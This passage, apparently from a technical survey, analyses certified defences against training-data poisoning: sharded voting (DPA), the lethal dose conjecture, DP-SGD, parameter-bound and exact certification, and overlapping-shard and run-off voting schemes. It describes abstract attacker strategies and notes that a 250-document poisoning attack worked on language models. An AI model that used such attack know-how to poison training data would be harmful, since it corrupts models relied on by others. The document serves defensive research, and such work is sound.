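This probably explains why small classifiers on easy tasks lose so little. If most of the remaining error is floor, as it may be when predicting income from census records, multiplying a tiny data term by four hardly matters. People use large networks for tasks where more data still helps, so the data term is large. Making a network larger also doesn't make up for a small shard. When Kim and colleagues trained on only 200 million tokens with standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes over the data tuned for each.

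### Rare classes and rare facts

The formula describes average loss, so it doesn't show how splitting affects rare kinds of data. If a class has 20 examples in the whole dataset and the defender uses 50 shards, on average about 33 shards contain no example of the class, and the base models trained on those shards can't learn to vote for it. The measured losses don't include this problem because CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class and ImageNet nearly does.

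Language models have this problem with facts. If ten documents mention a fact and the defender uses 500 shards, at least 490 base models never see it. The ten or fewer that do see it can still win the vote if the other models' votes are spread widely enough. But models that haven't seen the fact tend to make the same wrong guess, such as the most famous person with a similar name, and that guess then outvotes the correct answer. Even if no two of the other models agree, ten votes give a certified radius of at most five. Losing the fact would barely change the average loss, because so few tokens depend on it.

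### What a vote can repair

Voting corrects errors that differ between base models but not the errors they share. Suppose 101 base models are each right 60% of the time on a two-class task. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because it is rare for 51 or more models to be wrong about the same picture.

Now suppose that half of the pictures are easy and half are hard. Each base model classifies about 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly, so it still averages 60%. The majority vote is right on almost every easy picture and wrong on almost every hard one, so it scores about 50%, which is worse than a single base model. With many voters, voting raises accuracy on pictures where the right answer is the most common one and lowers it on the rest.

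A vote is easier to get right with more than two classes, because the correct class can win without a majority if it gets more votes than any other. This probably helped on MNIST, where the vote was far more accurate than the base models.

When ImageNet is split into 16 shards, the base models' errors are far from independent. Each model classifies 10.93% of the test pictures correctly. If every model had that chance on every picture, independently of the others, and spread its wrong votes evenly over the other 999 classes, two correct votes would usually win. The vote would then be right about 54% of the time, slightly more often than the single network trained on everything (52.53%). The real vote scored 18.29%, a gain of about seven points over one base model, compared with about 43 if errors were independent.

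The base models share errors for at least two reasons. Some pictures are harder than others for all of them, as in the example. Their wrong votes also tend to go to classes that resemble the correct one. A model that has seen 80 pictures of each breed of dog will often confuse one terrier breed with another, and a second model trained on 80 different pictures of each is likely to confuse the same two breeds.

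Voting improved accuracy about as much as giving each base model a little more than twice the data, but splitting had cut each model's data by a factor of nine or 16. The vote of nine models scored 23.57%, close to the 24.02% of one base model trained on a quarter of the data. The vote of 16 was about as accurate as one base model trained on a seventh of the data, which scored 18.56%. This comparison slightly understates the gain from voting, because the models with more data were also wider.

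Kim and colleagues found a similar gain in language models. They trained several models on the same 200 million tokens with different random seeds and averaged their predictions. A single model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57. Adding more models of that size lowered the loss towards a limit of 3.34, and the remaining gap shrank in proportion to one over the number of models. They estimated that better tuning and larger models matched standard training on 2.29 times as much data, and that adding ensembles raised this to 5.17 times, a further factor of about 2.3. Models trained on disjoint shards should differ more than these, which all saw the same data. Still, neither experiment suggests that combining predictions could make up for a sixteenfold loss of data.

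### When averaging loses almost nothing

For some simpler methods, averaging does make up for the split. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (*Divide and Conquer Kernel Ridge Regression*, 2013) proved this for kernel ridge regression, which predicts a number by fitting a smooth curve. They split the data at random into m equal parts, fitted a curve to each part and averaged the curves. Each fitted curve minimizes the average squared error on its part plus a penalty for roughness, whose weight, λ, controls how smooth the curve is.

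The expected squared error of the average is

variance / m + bias².

Variance measures how much a curve changes from one random part of the data to another. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the curves from every possible part, so every curve has the same bias. Averaging m curves divides the variance by m but does not change the bias.

The defender therefore wants base models with low bias, even if their variance is high. Suppose the best λ for a single part gives a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1. Averaging 16 parts reduces the error from 2 to 1.06. A smaller λ might give a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 3. Each curve then has an error of 3.1, but the average has an error of 0.29. Zhang and colleagues showed that λ should be as small as if each part contained the full dataset. Each curve is then under-regularised, so it follows the noise in its own part too closely,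 but averaging removes most of that noise. The error of the average is within a constant factor of the error of the best possible method with all the data.

The guarantee requires that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the noise has limited variance, and that the method can represent the true function. It also limits m. Leaving out constants, and assuming that the features have bounded values, the limits are:

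| Kind of curve | Largest number of parts |
|---|---|
| Combination of r fixed features | D / (r² log D) |
| Functions with limited slope (first-order Sobolev kernel) | D^(1/3) / log D |
| Very smooth functions (Gaussian kernel) | D / (log D)² |

If the true function lies outside the class, the general limit on m shrinks to roughly its square root.

Deep networks don't meet these conditions. With ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, the first limit allows about nine parts for 100 features and less than one for 1,000, while the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features. The missing constants could shift these numbers, and a split beyond the limit might still work, but the theorem wouldn't cover it. More basically, a network has to learn its features, whereas kernel methods fix theirs before any data is used. A network trained on a small shard probably learns poorer features,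 and all the shard models then share that weakness as bias, which reducing λ can't remove. The theorem also doesn't cover DPA's method of counting votes instead of averaging numbers.

Even so, the advice about low bias seems to carry over. When Kim and colleagues tuned their models for large ensembles rather than individual accuracy, the best settings used more passes over the data and less weight decay, a penalty on large parameters similar to λ. This lowered the limit from 3.34 to 3.27. However, their ensembles of 150-million-parameter models levelled off at a worse loss than they predicted for one very large model. Wang and Feizi narrowed their base models and trained them for fewer steps, which is the opposite of what the theory recommends because both changes tend to increase bias. Wider base models that train for longer might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, as SISA's better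 results with full-size networks also suggest.

Settings are hard to choose when each base model can use only its own part of the data, and Zhang and colleagues left open how to choose λ in this case. If a defender tuned the settings on the whole training set, every base model would depend on every example, and the certificate would no longer hold. The settings therefore have to come from trusted data or from a rule fixed in advance.

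### The computation left over

Splitting also leaves most of the usual training computation unspent. Training takes about 6·P·D arithmetic operations. For a given budget, the Chinchilla fit recommends increasing parameters and data roughly in proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter (*Chinchilla Scaling* puts the best ratio at 25.6). A shard model trained on D/k tokens should then have P/k parameters, and the computation is

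one shard model: 6 · (P/k) · (D/k) = 6PD / k²

all k shard models: k · 6PD / k² = 6PD / k.

For example, training a model with 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²³ operations. With 500 shards, each model has 100 million parameters and two billion tokens, and training all 500 takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.2% as many. The exact percentage depends on the exponents α and β. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a formula for the best model size in which parameters grow in proportion to data, as they do here, only if α equals β. With the original Chinchilla values, 0.339 and 0.285, the 500 models would use about 0.5%.

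The defender could use the remaining compute to train larger base models and to make repeated passes over each shard. Repetition doesn't weaken the certificate, because each example still affects only one base model. Its benefit depends on how much a model learns from text it has already seen.

A second pass over the training data is nearly as good as new data. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters and found that a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. At ordinary training budgets, the average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after four or five passes. With 500 million distinct tokens, they predict the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters after 5.3 passes. Further computation makes the model worse because the model fits its training text too closely. If each repeated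 token is worth half a fresh one, 5.3 passes are worth about three times as much data as one pass.

Better training methods let models benefit from more passes over the same data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay reduces overfitting from repeated data by about 70%. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, tuned the number of sequences per training step, cut the text into different sequences on each pass, and added weight decay to the layers that represent tokens. With these changes, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on a billion tokens kept improving for 32 passes instead of eight, and one with 153 million parameters kept improving for 240 instead of 40.

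At this scale, repetition could use up all the saved computation. The run with 1.5 billion parameters and 32 passes took nearly 1,000 times as much computation as the recommended single pass over a billion tokens with a 50-million-parameter model. Base models of that size would also require more computation for every prediction, and the gain is limited. At equal batch size, Min found that the best repeated run matched a single pass over six to eight times as much distinct text. If that holds for shards of other sizes, then with β = 0.3 the data term for 16 shards would be only 1.2 to 1.3 times that of a large model trained in one pass, instead of 2.3 times. For 500 shards it would still be about 3.5 to 3.8 times as large.

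The large model can also repeat its data, and extra passes close part of the gap only when it doesn't. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes barely changes when data and model size grow together, so it should be about the same for the large model as for a proportionally smaller shard model. Kim and colleagues estimated nearly the same exponent for standard training, for well-tuned single models and for ensembles, so the gain from better training should be the same factor at every dataset size. If both sides have unlimited computation, the factor k^β therefore remains in both comparisons, and 16 shards still multiply the data term by about 1.9 and 500 shards by about 4.4.

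Liu and Gore are more optimistic about reusing data. They argue that the number of training steps limits a language model more than the amount of distinct text, if the text is varied enough. The experiments with repeated data support this for the first few passes. After that, the amount of distinct text does matter. Min found that the lowest reachable loss kept falling as the pool grew from a third of a billion tokens to three billion.

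Having little data may be less of a problem in fine-tuning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training a language model repeatedly on a small set of long worked solutions could work better than using the same amount of computation on more examples. That model had already learned from a very large general dataset, unlike a base model trained from scratch on one shard.

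## Could any defence avoid the trade-off?

In DPA, the largest possible radius multiplied by the shard size cannot exceed half the dataset. This limit comes from splitting the data, but *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that defences that work in other ways cannot escape it either. According to the conjecture, if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict an input correctly, a defence that receives N examples can tolerate at most a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones, where the constant does not depend on N or n.

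The formal version considers one input and its most likely label. It defines n as the size of the smallest training set from which some learner predicts that label with at least a chosen probability, such as 75%. The conjecture is that, for any learner and any training set size N, some attack reduces the learner to random guessing on that input, and the attack's average size is at most a constant times N/n. Because the conjecture applies to one input at a time, the lethal dose varies between inputs in the same task. On MNIST, models usually learn the digit 1 easily, while 6, 8 and 9 look more alike, so an attacker should need fewer changes to make a model misclassify an 8 than a 1.

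### Two worlds that a learner must tell apart

Suppose a dataset holds 50,000 labelled pictures, and 1% of them show a certain kind of mushroom. The mushroom is edible in world A and poisonous in world B, and the worlds are otherwise identical. The total variation distance between two distributions, written δ, is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. Here δ is 0.01, because a random training example is a mushroom labelled "edible" with probability 1% in world A and 0% in world B, and no event's probability differs by more.

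A learner can only guess about the mushroom until it has seen one. A clean sample of 100 pictures contains one mushroom on average and has a 63% chance of containing at least one, so n is about 100.

The full dataset contains about 500 mushrooms. If an attacker in world A relabels all of them, the dataset looks exactly like a clean one from world B. Any defence that answers correctly in world B will then be wrong in world A, because it sees the same data in both. The lethal dose is therefore about 500 altered examples, which equals N/n.

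Each altered example counts as two changes, so this attack has a size of 1,000. An attack half that size is enough to reduce the learner to guessing. The attacker can remove all 500 mushrooms, add 500 with the opposite label, or relabel 250, and each option leaves equal evidence for the two answers.

Wang and colleagues proved both halves of this argument for any two distributions. They used the coupling lemma, a standard result, to draw examples from the two worlds in pairs whose members are identical with probability 1 − δ.

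1. Draw n pairs. The probability that at least one pair differs is at most nδ. If no pair differs, the learner receives the same data in both worlds. Its probability of answering "edible" can therefore differ between the worlds by at most nδ.
2. A learner that is right 75% of the time in both worlds answers "edible" at least 75% of the time in A and at most 25% in B. The difference is 50 points, so nδ must be at least 0.5. With δ = 0.01, the learner needs at least 50 examples. (In the mushroom example it actually needs 69.)
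3. The attacker takes the N examples from world A and replaces each with its partner from world B. This alters δN examples on average, and the result has exactly the same distribution as clean data from world B.

So a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples, and an attacker needs to alter about δN. If 1/δ examples are also enough for the learner, the lethal dose is on the order of N/n, as the conjecture claims.

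### The cases with proofs

Wang and colleagues analysed three idealised tasks. In the easiest, which they call bijection uncovering, the learner can already tell which pictures belong together and only has to learn which label goes with which group. With k groups, it needs on the order of k examples. An attacker can swap the labels of two groups, which alters an average of 2N/k of the N training examples.

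The hardest task is instance memorisation. There are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can determine an input's label only if that input was in its training data. The learner needs on the order of m examples, and an attacker can remove every copy of any given input, about N/m of them.

The removal attack sets a limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture. If R examples hold all the evidence on a question, no defence can give an informed answer after an attacker removes them, so no informed answer can have a certified radius of R or more. For example, if only ten documents in a training set mention a fact, no method that learns the fact only from that set can certify it against ten removals.

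In the third task, isotropic Gaussian classification, each of k classes is a round cloud of points, all with the same spread, and the learner must find the cloud whose centre is nearest to the input. The difficulty depends on how much farther away the second-nearest centre is. If Δ is the total variation distance between two clouds whose centres are separated by that difference, the learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ examples. An attacker can make the second-nearest centre the nearest by moving that class's points towards the input, which alters about ΔN/k examples.

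This proof has a gap, because k/Δ is only the minimum number of examples a learner needs. In the first two tasks, a learner that memorises its examples succeeds with about that many, but when two clouds are almost equally near, it may need far more. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time in one world and 49% in the other, so that δ is 0.02 and 1/δ is 50. Telling the worlds apart 84% of the time takes about 2,500 flips, so with a million flips, N/n is 400. But in the first world heads will lead by about 20,000, and an attacker has to insert or remove about that many flips to erase the lead. Counting heads therefore tolerates dozens of times the conjectured dose, and the ratio grows without limit as the coin gets closer to fair.

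Taken literally, the conjecture fails for tasks in which each example provides only weak evidence. The two-worlds limit still holds there, since δN is also 20,000. The exception isn't evidence against DPA either. If every shard holds a single flip, a million base models vote 510,000 to 490,000, and the certified radius is 10,000, half of what the attacker needs. DPA works here because the flips are independent, whereas image classifiers trained on different shards share many of their errors.

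### Why DPA would be close to the best possible

Suppose each shard holds n examples, and a model trained on n clean examples is more likely to choose the right label than any rival label by a margin M. With N/n shards, the right label leads by about M × N/n votes, so

radius ≈ (M / 2) × (N / n).

If no defence can tolerate more than a constant times N/n changes, DPA is within a constant factor of the best. In the mushroom example, the defender could use 500 shards of 100 pictures. About 317 of the shards would contain a mushroom. If the other 183 models guess and their votes split evenly, the right answer leads by 317 votes and the radius is 158, about a third of the 500 changes that defeat any defence.

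Conversely, if some defence clearly beats DPA, there should be a learner that is more data-efficient than DPA's base models. Wang and colleagues tested this on a defence that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures by their nearest neighbours in the training set. This defence tolerated far more poisoning than DPA when the defender accepted low clean accuracy. It compared pictures by a hand-designed summary of the directions of their edges, instead of learning features from data. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA's base models the same summary and a similar nearest-neighbour rule, DPA became about as robust. The advantage in this case came from the learner and not from a better way of resisting poison, though one example can't establish the conjecture.

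A defence that tolerated ten times as much poison as DPA would be very valuable, and it would not contradict the conjecture, which specifies the tolerable amount of poison only "within a constant factor".

The proofs also cover only certain learners. In bijection uncovering, if someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training data, the learner's answers must swap too. This condition rules out a learner that always gives the same answer, but also a model that has already learned to recognise cats from a source the attacker cannot reach. A defence can therefore avoid the limit by using trusted outside knowledge.

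The conjecture assumes a strong attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data, can both insert and remove examples, and aims the whole attack at one input. An attacker who can only add pages to a web crawl, and has only a rough idea of what else is in it, may need much more poisoned data.

The greatest practical weakness is that n refers to the best possible learner, and real networks are far from that. If a perfect feature extractor for ImageNet left only the names of the 1,000 classes to be learned, the bound for bijection uncovering implies that naming a given class correctly 75% of the time would take at least about 350 pictures, and N/n would be about 3,700. In the ensemble of 16 shards, each network had 80,000 pictures, the vote was right 18% of the time, and no certificate could exceed eight insertions. The conjecture doesn't rule out much better certificates on such a task,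 but they would have to come from learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues doubled the attack sizes that DPA tolerates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on traffic signs just by changing the base models' data augmentation.

### Other theory of targeted poisoning

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody studied the question in 2021 using PAC learning, a framework for calculating how many examples a learner needs to be "probably approximately correct". According to Wang and colleagues, the 2021 paper's main result is that a defender can withstand poisoning if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset, so that their share shrinks towards zero. The conjecture's more specific claim is that the breaking point is a share of about 1/n. In both cases, as with DPA, a larger dataset makes it easier to withstand an attack that needs a fixed number of documents.

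An earlier theorem, by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), seems to suggest the opposite. It describes an attack that replaces only about √N examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is around 220 out of 50,000. The theorem applies when the attacker would have a non-negligible chance of success without doing anything, and that condition probably explains the difference. The balance of evidence in a random sample varies by about √N examples by chance, so if chance sometimes produces the wrong answer, replacing about that many examples can produce it reliably. A defence that is almost never wrong on clean data isn't vulnerable in this way.

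Stronger guarantees exist for simple models. For example, Balcan and colleagues proved that a learner can find a good linear boundary from poisoned data if the clean data follow a certain regular distribution. Photographs and text are not known to follow such a distribution.

### Private training on all the data

Several methods certify training on the whole dataset without splitting it into shards. One uses differential privacy, which limits how much a single person's data can affect a computation's result. Training is differentially private if, for any set of possible trained models, adding or removing one example changes the probability of getting a model from that set by at most a fixed factor, plus a small allowance. Because this bound holds for any example, it also limits the effect of a poisoned one.

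The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes for each one the change in the parameters that would reduce the error on it (its gradient, up to sign), and moves the parameters by the average. DP-SGD changes this in three places:

1. It includes each example in the batch at random, with a small fixed probability.
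2. It shortens any gradient that is longer than a set limit, so that no example can pull harder than that.
3. It adds random noise to the sum before updating the parameters.

Because training is random, the defender trains many models on the full dataset, estimates how often they predict each class, and predicts the most frequent one. The certificate applies to this combined prediction, not to any single model, and holds if no permitted change to the data could shift the frequencies enough to change the winning class. DPA also uses a vote, but it trains each model on a small part of the data without noise, while this method trains each model on all the data with noise.

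*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* puts both methods into one framework. It treats DPA as a procedure that picks one of its k shards at random and trains on it. If an attacker changes R examples, the probability of picking an affected shard is at most R/k, and the usual DPA certificate follows. In DP-SGD, every planted example can influence every model, but only slightly.

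The experiments compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, with 100 shards for DPA, and on MNIST, with 100, 150 and 200. For DP-SGD, the batches held 128 pictures on average, the limit on gradient length was 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 in each parameter. With so much noise and such small batches, DP-SGD behaves almost as if every example took part in every step under much stronger noise. From this approximation, the radius is about

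radius ≈ ½ · (z(p₁) − z(p₂)) · Nσ / (b√T),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of models that choose the winner and the runner-up, z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, σ is the noise, b is the batch size and T is the number of steps. Eight passes over CIFAR-10 take 3,125 steps, which gives these radii:

| Winner's share, with the rest going to one rival | DP-SGD, 8 passes | DPA, 100 shards |
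|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 26 | 40 |
| 99% | 48 | 49 |
| 99.9% | 64 | 50 at most |

At the same level of agreement, DPA certifies more than DP-SGD until the vote is almost unanimous. But the two methods usually won't reach the same level. Each DP-SGD model learns from 50,000 pictures, while each DPA model learns from 500, so the DP-SGD models may agree more often unless the noise spoils what they learn.

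By the same formula, the defender can double the radius only by doubling the noise or cutting the number of training steps to a quarter, and both tend to make the models less accurate. The noise is a particular problem for large networks because DP-SGD adds it to every parameter. The network in these experiments, a ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters, so the noise added at each step has a length of about 10,000, while the sum of the 128 gradients has a length of at most 128. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and largely cancels out, while the useful signal builds up.

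Both methods also started every network from parameters already trained on a separate dataset, ImageNet, and the researchers assumed that nobody had poisoned those parameters. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about large networks that learn everything from suspect data.

DP-SGD also needs far more computation than DPA. Even if all the sampled models agree, the defender needs about 300 of them to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of all models trained this way would agree, and about 3,000 to conclude the same for 99.9%. In these experiments, DP-SGD also processed 50 randomly altered copies of each picture, so 300 models making eight passes each would process six billion pictures. The 100 DPA models made at most 400 passes over their own shards, or 20 million pictures in total. The DP-SGD certificate also has a small probability of error because it rests on a sample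 of models, whereas DPA's certificate is certain.

Proofs of this kind are easy to get wrong. The same work corrects a certificate that Liu and colleagues published for DP-SGD. Changing r examples can move the sum of the gradients r times as far as changing one, so the noise hides the change r times less well. Their proof assumed that the sum could move no further than it could with one changed example, which made the certificate too strong.

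DP-SGD is also subject to the two-worlds limit, because its answers depend on the training data too. If its noise hides the influence of any 50 examples, it also hides a pattern that appears in only 50 examples. DP-SGD therefore loses accuracy on rare classes and rare facts, as splitting does. Common patterns may survive better than under splitting, because the model can learn from all the examples of them.

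### Bounds on the parameters

DPA and DP-SGD both change how the model learns. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one model in the ordinary way and certifies it by calculating how far an attacker could have moved its parameters.

The simplest version keeps an interval for each parameter that contains every value the attacker could have produced so far. Suppose that one example in a batch of 100 may be poisoned, that its gradient for some parameter can be anything from −1 to 1, and that each step moves the parameter by a tenth of the average gradient. After one step, the attacker can have moved the parameter by at most 0.001 in either direction from where a gradient of zero would have left it. In the next step, the gradients of the 99 clean examples are uncertain too, because they depend on the parameters. The calculation accounts for this uncertainty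 and any new poison in that batch, and continues until the last step. If no combination of parameters within the final intervals changes the prediction, it is certified.

The intervals are always wide enough but often much too wide, because they treat the parameters as independent. If two parameters can each range from 0 to 1 but are always equal, their difference is always zero, yet the intervals alone allow a difference anywhere from −1 to 1. Errors like this carry into the next step and grow during training, so the certificate can fail even though no real attack would work.

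Sosnin and colleagues also describe tighter bounds. A polytope, a region with flat sides, can represent how two parameters move together, but the defender then has to solve optimisation problems at every training step. Mixed-integer constraints, which combine continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices, are even tighter, but solving them exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

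The method assumes that the initial parameters, training settings and data order stay fixed, and that a poisoned example replaces the original in the same batch. An inserted example that pushed all the later ones into different batches would break this assumption. DPA's hash avoids this problem. Sosnin and colleagues say that they could relax their assumptions, but that doing so would require more computation and loosen the bounds.

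They also suggest combining their method with ensembles. DPA assumes that one planted example is enough to change a vote. If parameter bounds could prove that some votes withstand two or three, the same vote count would give a larger certified radius. But the shards would still be small, so the base models would be no more accurate.

### Solving for the worst attack

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Yes-or-no variables record which examples the attacker alters, and equations describe how each alteration affects the gradients and parameters. A general-purpose solver then searches for the attack that does the most damage.

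Each attack the solver finds gives a lower bound on the worst possible damage, and the solver also calculates an upper bound that no attack can exceed. When the two bounds are equal, the solver has proved that no attack does more damage than the worst one it found. If it runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate, though it may overstate the damage an attack could do.

The models and datasets were tiny. Every model had a single linear layer, and the solver had up to one hour for each problem.

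| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 4 | tell two species of flower apart |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 9 | separate two interlocking crescents of points |
| Diabetes | 320 | 10 | predict how far the disease has progressed |

On Halfmoons, the solver could prove within the hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. The number of possible attacks grows quickly, from about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 to 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Methods that carry bounds through training step by step ran much faster but certified none of the test examples in any of these experiments. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets. A single altered example probably matters more in a small dataset, because each step averages over fewer gradients.

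Exact certification avoids shards, added noise and loose bounds, and the only trade-off is more computation. A much faster solver still wouldn't make ordinary training robust, because the method only measures how much poison an existing training procedure tolerates. On the Halfmoons dataset, changing five labels in the most damaging way moved the boundary between the classes a long way.

Large language models would face the same problem. The attack with 250 planted documents worked in experiments by Souly and colleagues, so no certificate for ordinary training, however precise, could guarantee normal output against it.

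## Do overlapping shards or better voting rules help?

The DPA certificate pessimistically assumes that one planted example is enough to control a base model, that every model the attacker reaches had voted for the winning class, and that models that preferred a third class contribute nothing. Researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time while still giving each base model about the same amount of data. This raises certified accuracy, usually by a few percentage points, but hardly changes clean accuracy.

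### Finite Aggregation

In Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues hash the data into k × d small shards and train k × d base models, each on d of them. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, as in DPA with k shards, but each example is used to train d models instead of one.

There are also d times as many votes, so an example still reaches only 1/k of them. The defender gains because the attacker has less choice about which votes to change. As in DPA, switching a vote from the winner to the rival narrows the lead by two, switching one from a third class narrows it by one, and a vote the rival already had changes nothing. A DPA attacker can aim every planted example at a model that voted for the winner, but under Finite Aggregation each planted example affects all d models that share a small shard, and some of them usually voted for something else.

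Suppose DPA has six base models, of which three vote for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One planted example can turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which makes the count 2 to 2. If dog wins ties, the prediction changes, so the radius is 0.

With 12 base models and the same vote shares, six vote for cat and two each for dog, deer and bird. Each small shard feeds two neighbouring models, and the cat votes alternate with the others, so an attacker who poisons one small shard can change only one cat vote. The most damaging shard to poison feeds a cat model and a deer or bird model. If both switch to dog, cat still wins by 5 to 4, so the radius is 1.

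If the cat models had been next to one another, the attacker could have changed two cat votes at once and forced a 4-to-4 tie. Overlap therefore helps only when models that share data vote differently, so it adds nothing to a unanimous vote.

The defender computes the certificate by adding up, for each small shard, how far the d models that use it could narrow the lead. The prediction is safe against an attack of size r if the r largest sums total no more than the lead, or the lead minus one vote if the rival wins ties. This total may count some models twice, which can only make the certificate more conservative.

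On CIFAR-10 with k = 250 and d = 16, this calculation gave half of the test pictures a larger radius than the DPA formula did for the same base models, by 3.2 on average. With k = 50 and d = 32, 38% of the pictures gained, by 1.2 on average. The defender has to train d times as many models as with DPA, which took 47.3 hours on one graphics card for k = 250 and d = 16, compared with about three hours for DPA.

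The gain from overlap shrinks for large attacks. With k = 50, DPA needs a lead of 40 votes out of 50 to survive an attack of size 20. Nearly all the models must then agree, and overlap has little effect when there is so little disagreement.

### Random subsamples

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, certify bagging, the classical method of training each model on its own random sample of the data. Each sample contains s examples drawn with replacement from the N in the training set, and the method predicts the class that a model trained on such a sample is most likely to choose.

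A sample avoids r altered examples with probability (1 − r/N)^s. For CIFAR-10 and samples of 500 pictures, one altered picture appears in about 1% of samples, the same share of the votes that it would reach with 100 shards. But the certificates differ, even if the winner leads by 50 percentage points under both methods:

| Attack | Bagging, samples of 500 | DPA, 100 shards |
|---|---|---|
| Removing pictures | 69 | 25 |
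| Inserting pictures | 40 | 25 |
| Altering pictures | 28 | 12 |

The bagging figures are calculated from Jia and colleagues' formulas, using exact vote shares. An altered picture counts once under bagging, rather than twice as under DPA, because it replaces the original in every sample that would have drawn it. Inserted pictures land in random samples, so the attacker can't target the models that vote for the winner. Finite Aggregation has the same advantage, and it becomes a form of bagging as d approaches infinity.

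In practice the defender can train only some of the possible models, so they must estimate the vote shares. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and required 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 test certificates were correct. If the winner received 70% of those votes and the runner-up 20%, the lead they could rely on would be about 34 points instead of 50, and the certificate would cover about 18 altered pictures instead of 28. The permitted risk of error also covers a fixed number of predictions, which doesn't suit a service that keeps answering new queries. On the other hand, bagging doesn't require deterministic training.

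Whether random sampling or DPA does better seems to depend on the attack. Using random sampling, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of MNIST digits against 100 altered examples. DPA counts each alteration as two changes, so this is an attack of size 200, and DPA certified 86.45% against it with 1,200 shards. But DPA certified 92.11% against 100 insertions. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that DPA certified over 46% of pictures at attack size 10, while random-sampling methods stayed below 40%, but they don't adjust for the different ways of counting alterations. The sample sizes and networks also differed, so none of these comparisons shows the effect of sampling alone.

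### One attack on many predictions

Bagging with a small, fixed set of random samples is much weaker, because some examples end up in many samples by chance and an attacker can choose those. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random draw with hash functions. One hash function gives DPA's split. If the defender wants more models of the same size, a second hash function splits the whole dataset differently, and each example reaches one model per split. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, this hash bagging certified 58.64% of test images at attack size 5, while ordinary bagging with a fixed set of samples certified none.

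But certified robustness was highest with one split (which is DPA) and fell slightly with more. This is because Chen and colleagues' calculation assumes the attacker can pick the most damaging models in each split separately. Finite Aggregation accounts for which models share an example, so it can benefit from the overlap.

Chen and colleagues also propose a collective certificate, a lower bound on how many predictions survive any single attack. DPA's certified accuracy instead assumes a separate attack on each test picture.

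For example, suppose there are five base models and two test pictures, and the correct class wins ties. Models 1 and 2 classify the first picture correctly, models 3 and 4 classify the second correctly, and the wrong votes for each picture all go to different classes. An attacker who controls model 1 or 2 can change the first prediction, and one who controls model 3 or 4 can change the second, so neither prediction has a certificate against one insertion. But no single insertion can change both, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least one stays correct.

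Chen and colleagues looked for the worst attack on a whole test set using an integer program, an optimisation problem whose yes-or-no variables represent whether the attacker controls each base model. Solving it exactly was too slow for 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, so they divided the test set into groups and added up the groups' worst cases. With 50 models, certified accuracy rose from 58.64% to 61.47% at attack size 5, and from 47.05% to 51.13% at size 10.

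This requires no extra models and changes no predictions. It is useful against an attacker who wants to make a classifier worse overall. It doesn't help against a targeted attack, because it guarantees how many predictions poisoning can't change, but not which ones.

### A second vote between the two leaders

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting. The base models first vote as usual, then all of them vote again between the two leading classes, each choosing the one it scores higher. The second round uses information that the first ignores. For example, a base model that votes for deer may still score cat higher than dog.

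Suppose there are 50 shards. In the first round, cat gets 20 votes, dog 16, deer 6, and frog, horse, ship and truck 2 each. Cat wins ties with any of these. Cat leads dog by 4 votes, so the plain vote has a radius of 2.

Fourteen models voted for neither cat nor dog. If 12 of them prefer cat, cat wins the run-off by 32 to 18. An attacker could try to change the result in three ways:

1. Make dog win the run-off. Seven changed votes give a tie at 25, which cat wins, so the attacker needs eight.
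2. Keep cat out of the run-off. Two other classes must then overtake it in the first round. The cheapest way is to turn cat votes into deer votes. After seven, cat and deer are tied at 13 and cat goes through. After eight, dog has 16, deer 14 and cat 12.
3. Replace dog with another class that then beats cat. Deer could overtake dog with five changed votes, but suppose that 36 of the 50 models prefer cat to deer. Deer would then need 12 changed votes to win the run-off. Any other class needs at least eight just to overtake dog.

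Each of the attacker's three ways to change the prediction requires at least eight changed votes, so the certified radius is 7 instead of 2. The certificate is based on whichever way requires the fewest changed votes, and it holds because each planted example still affects only one model.

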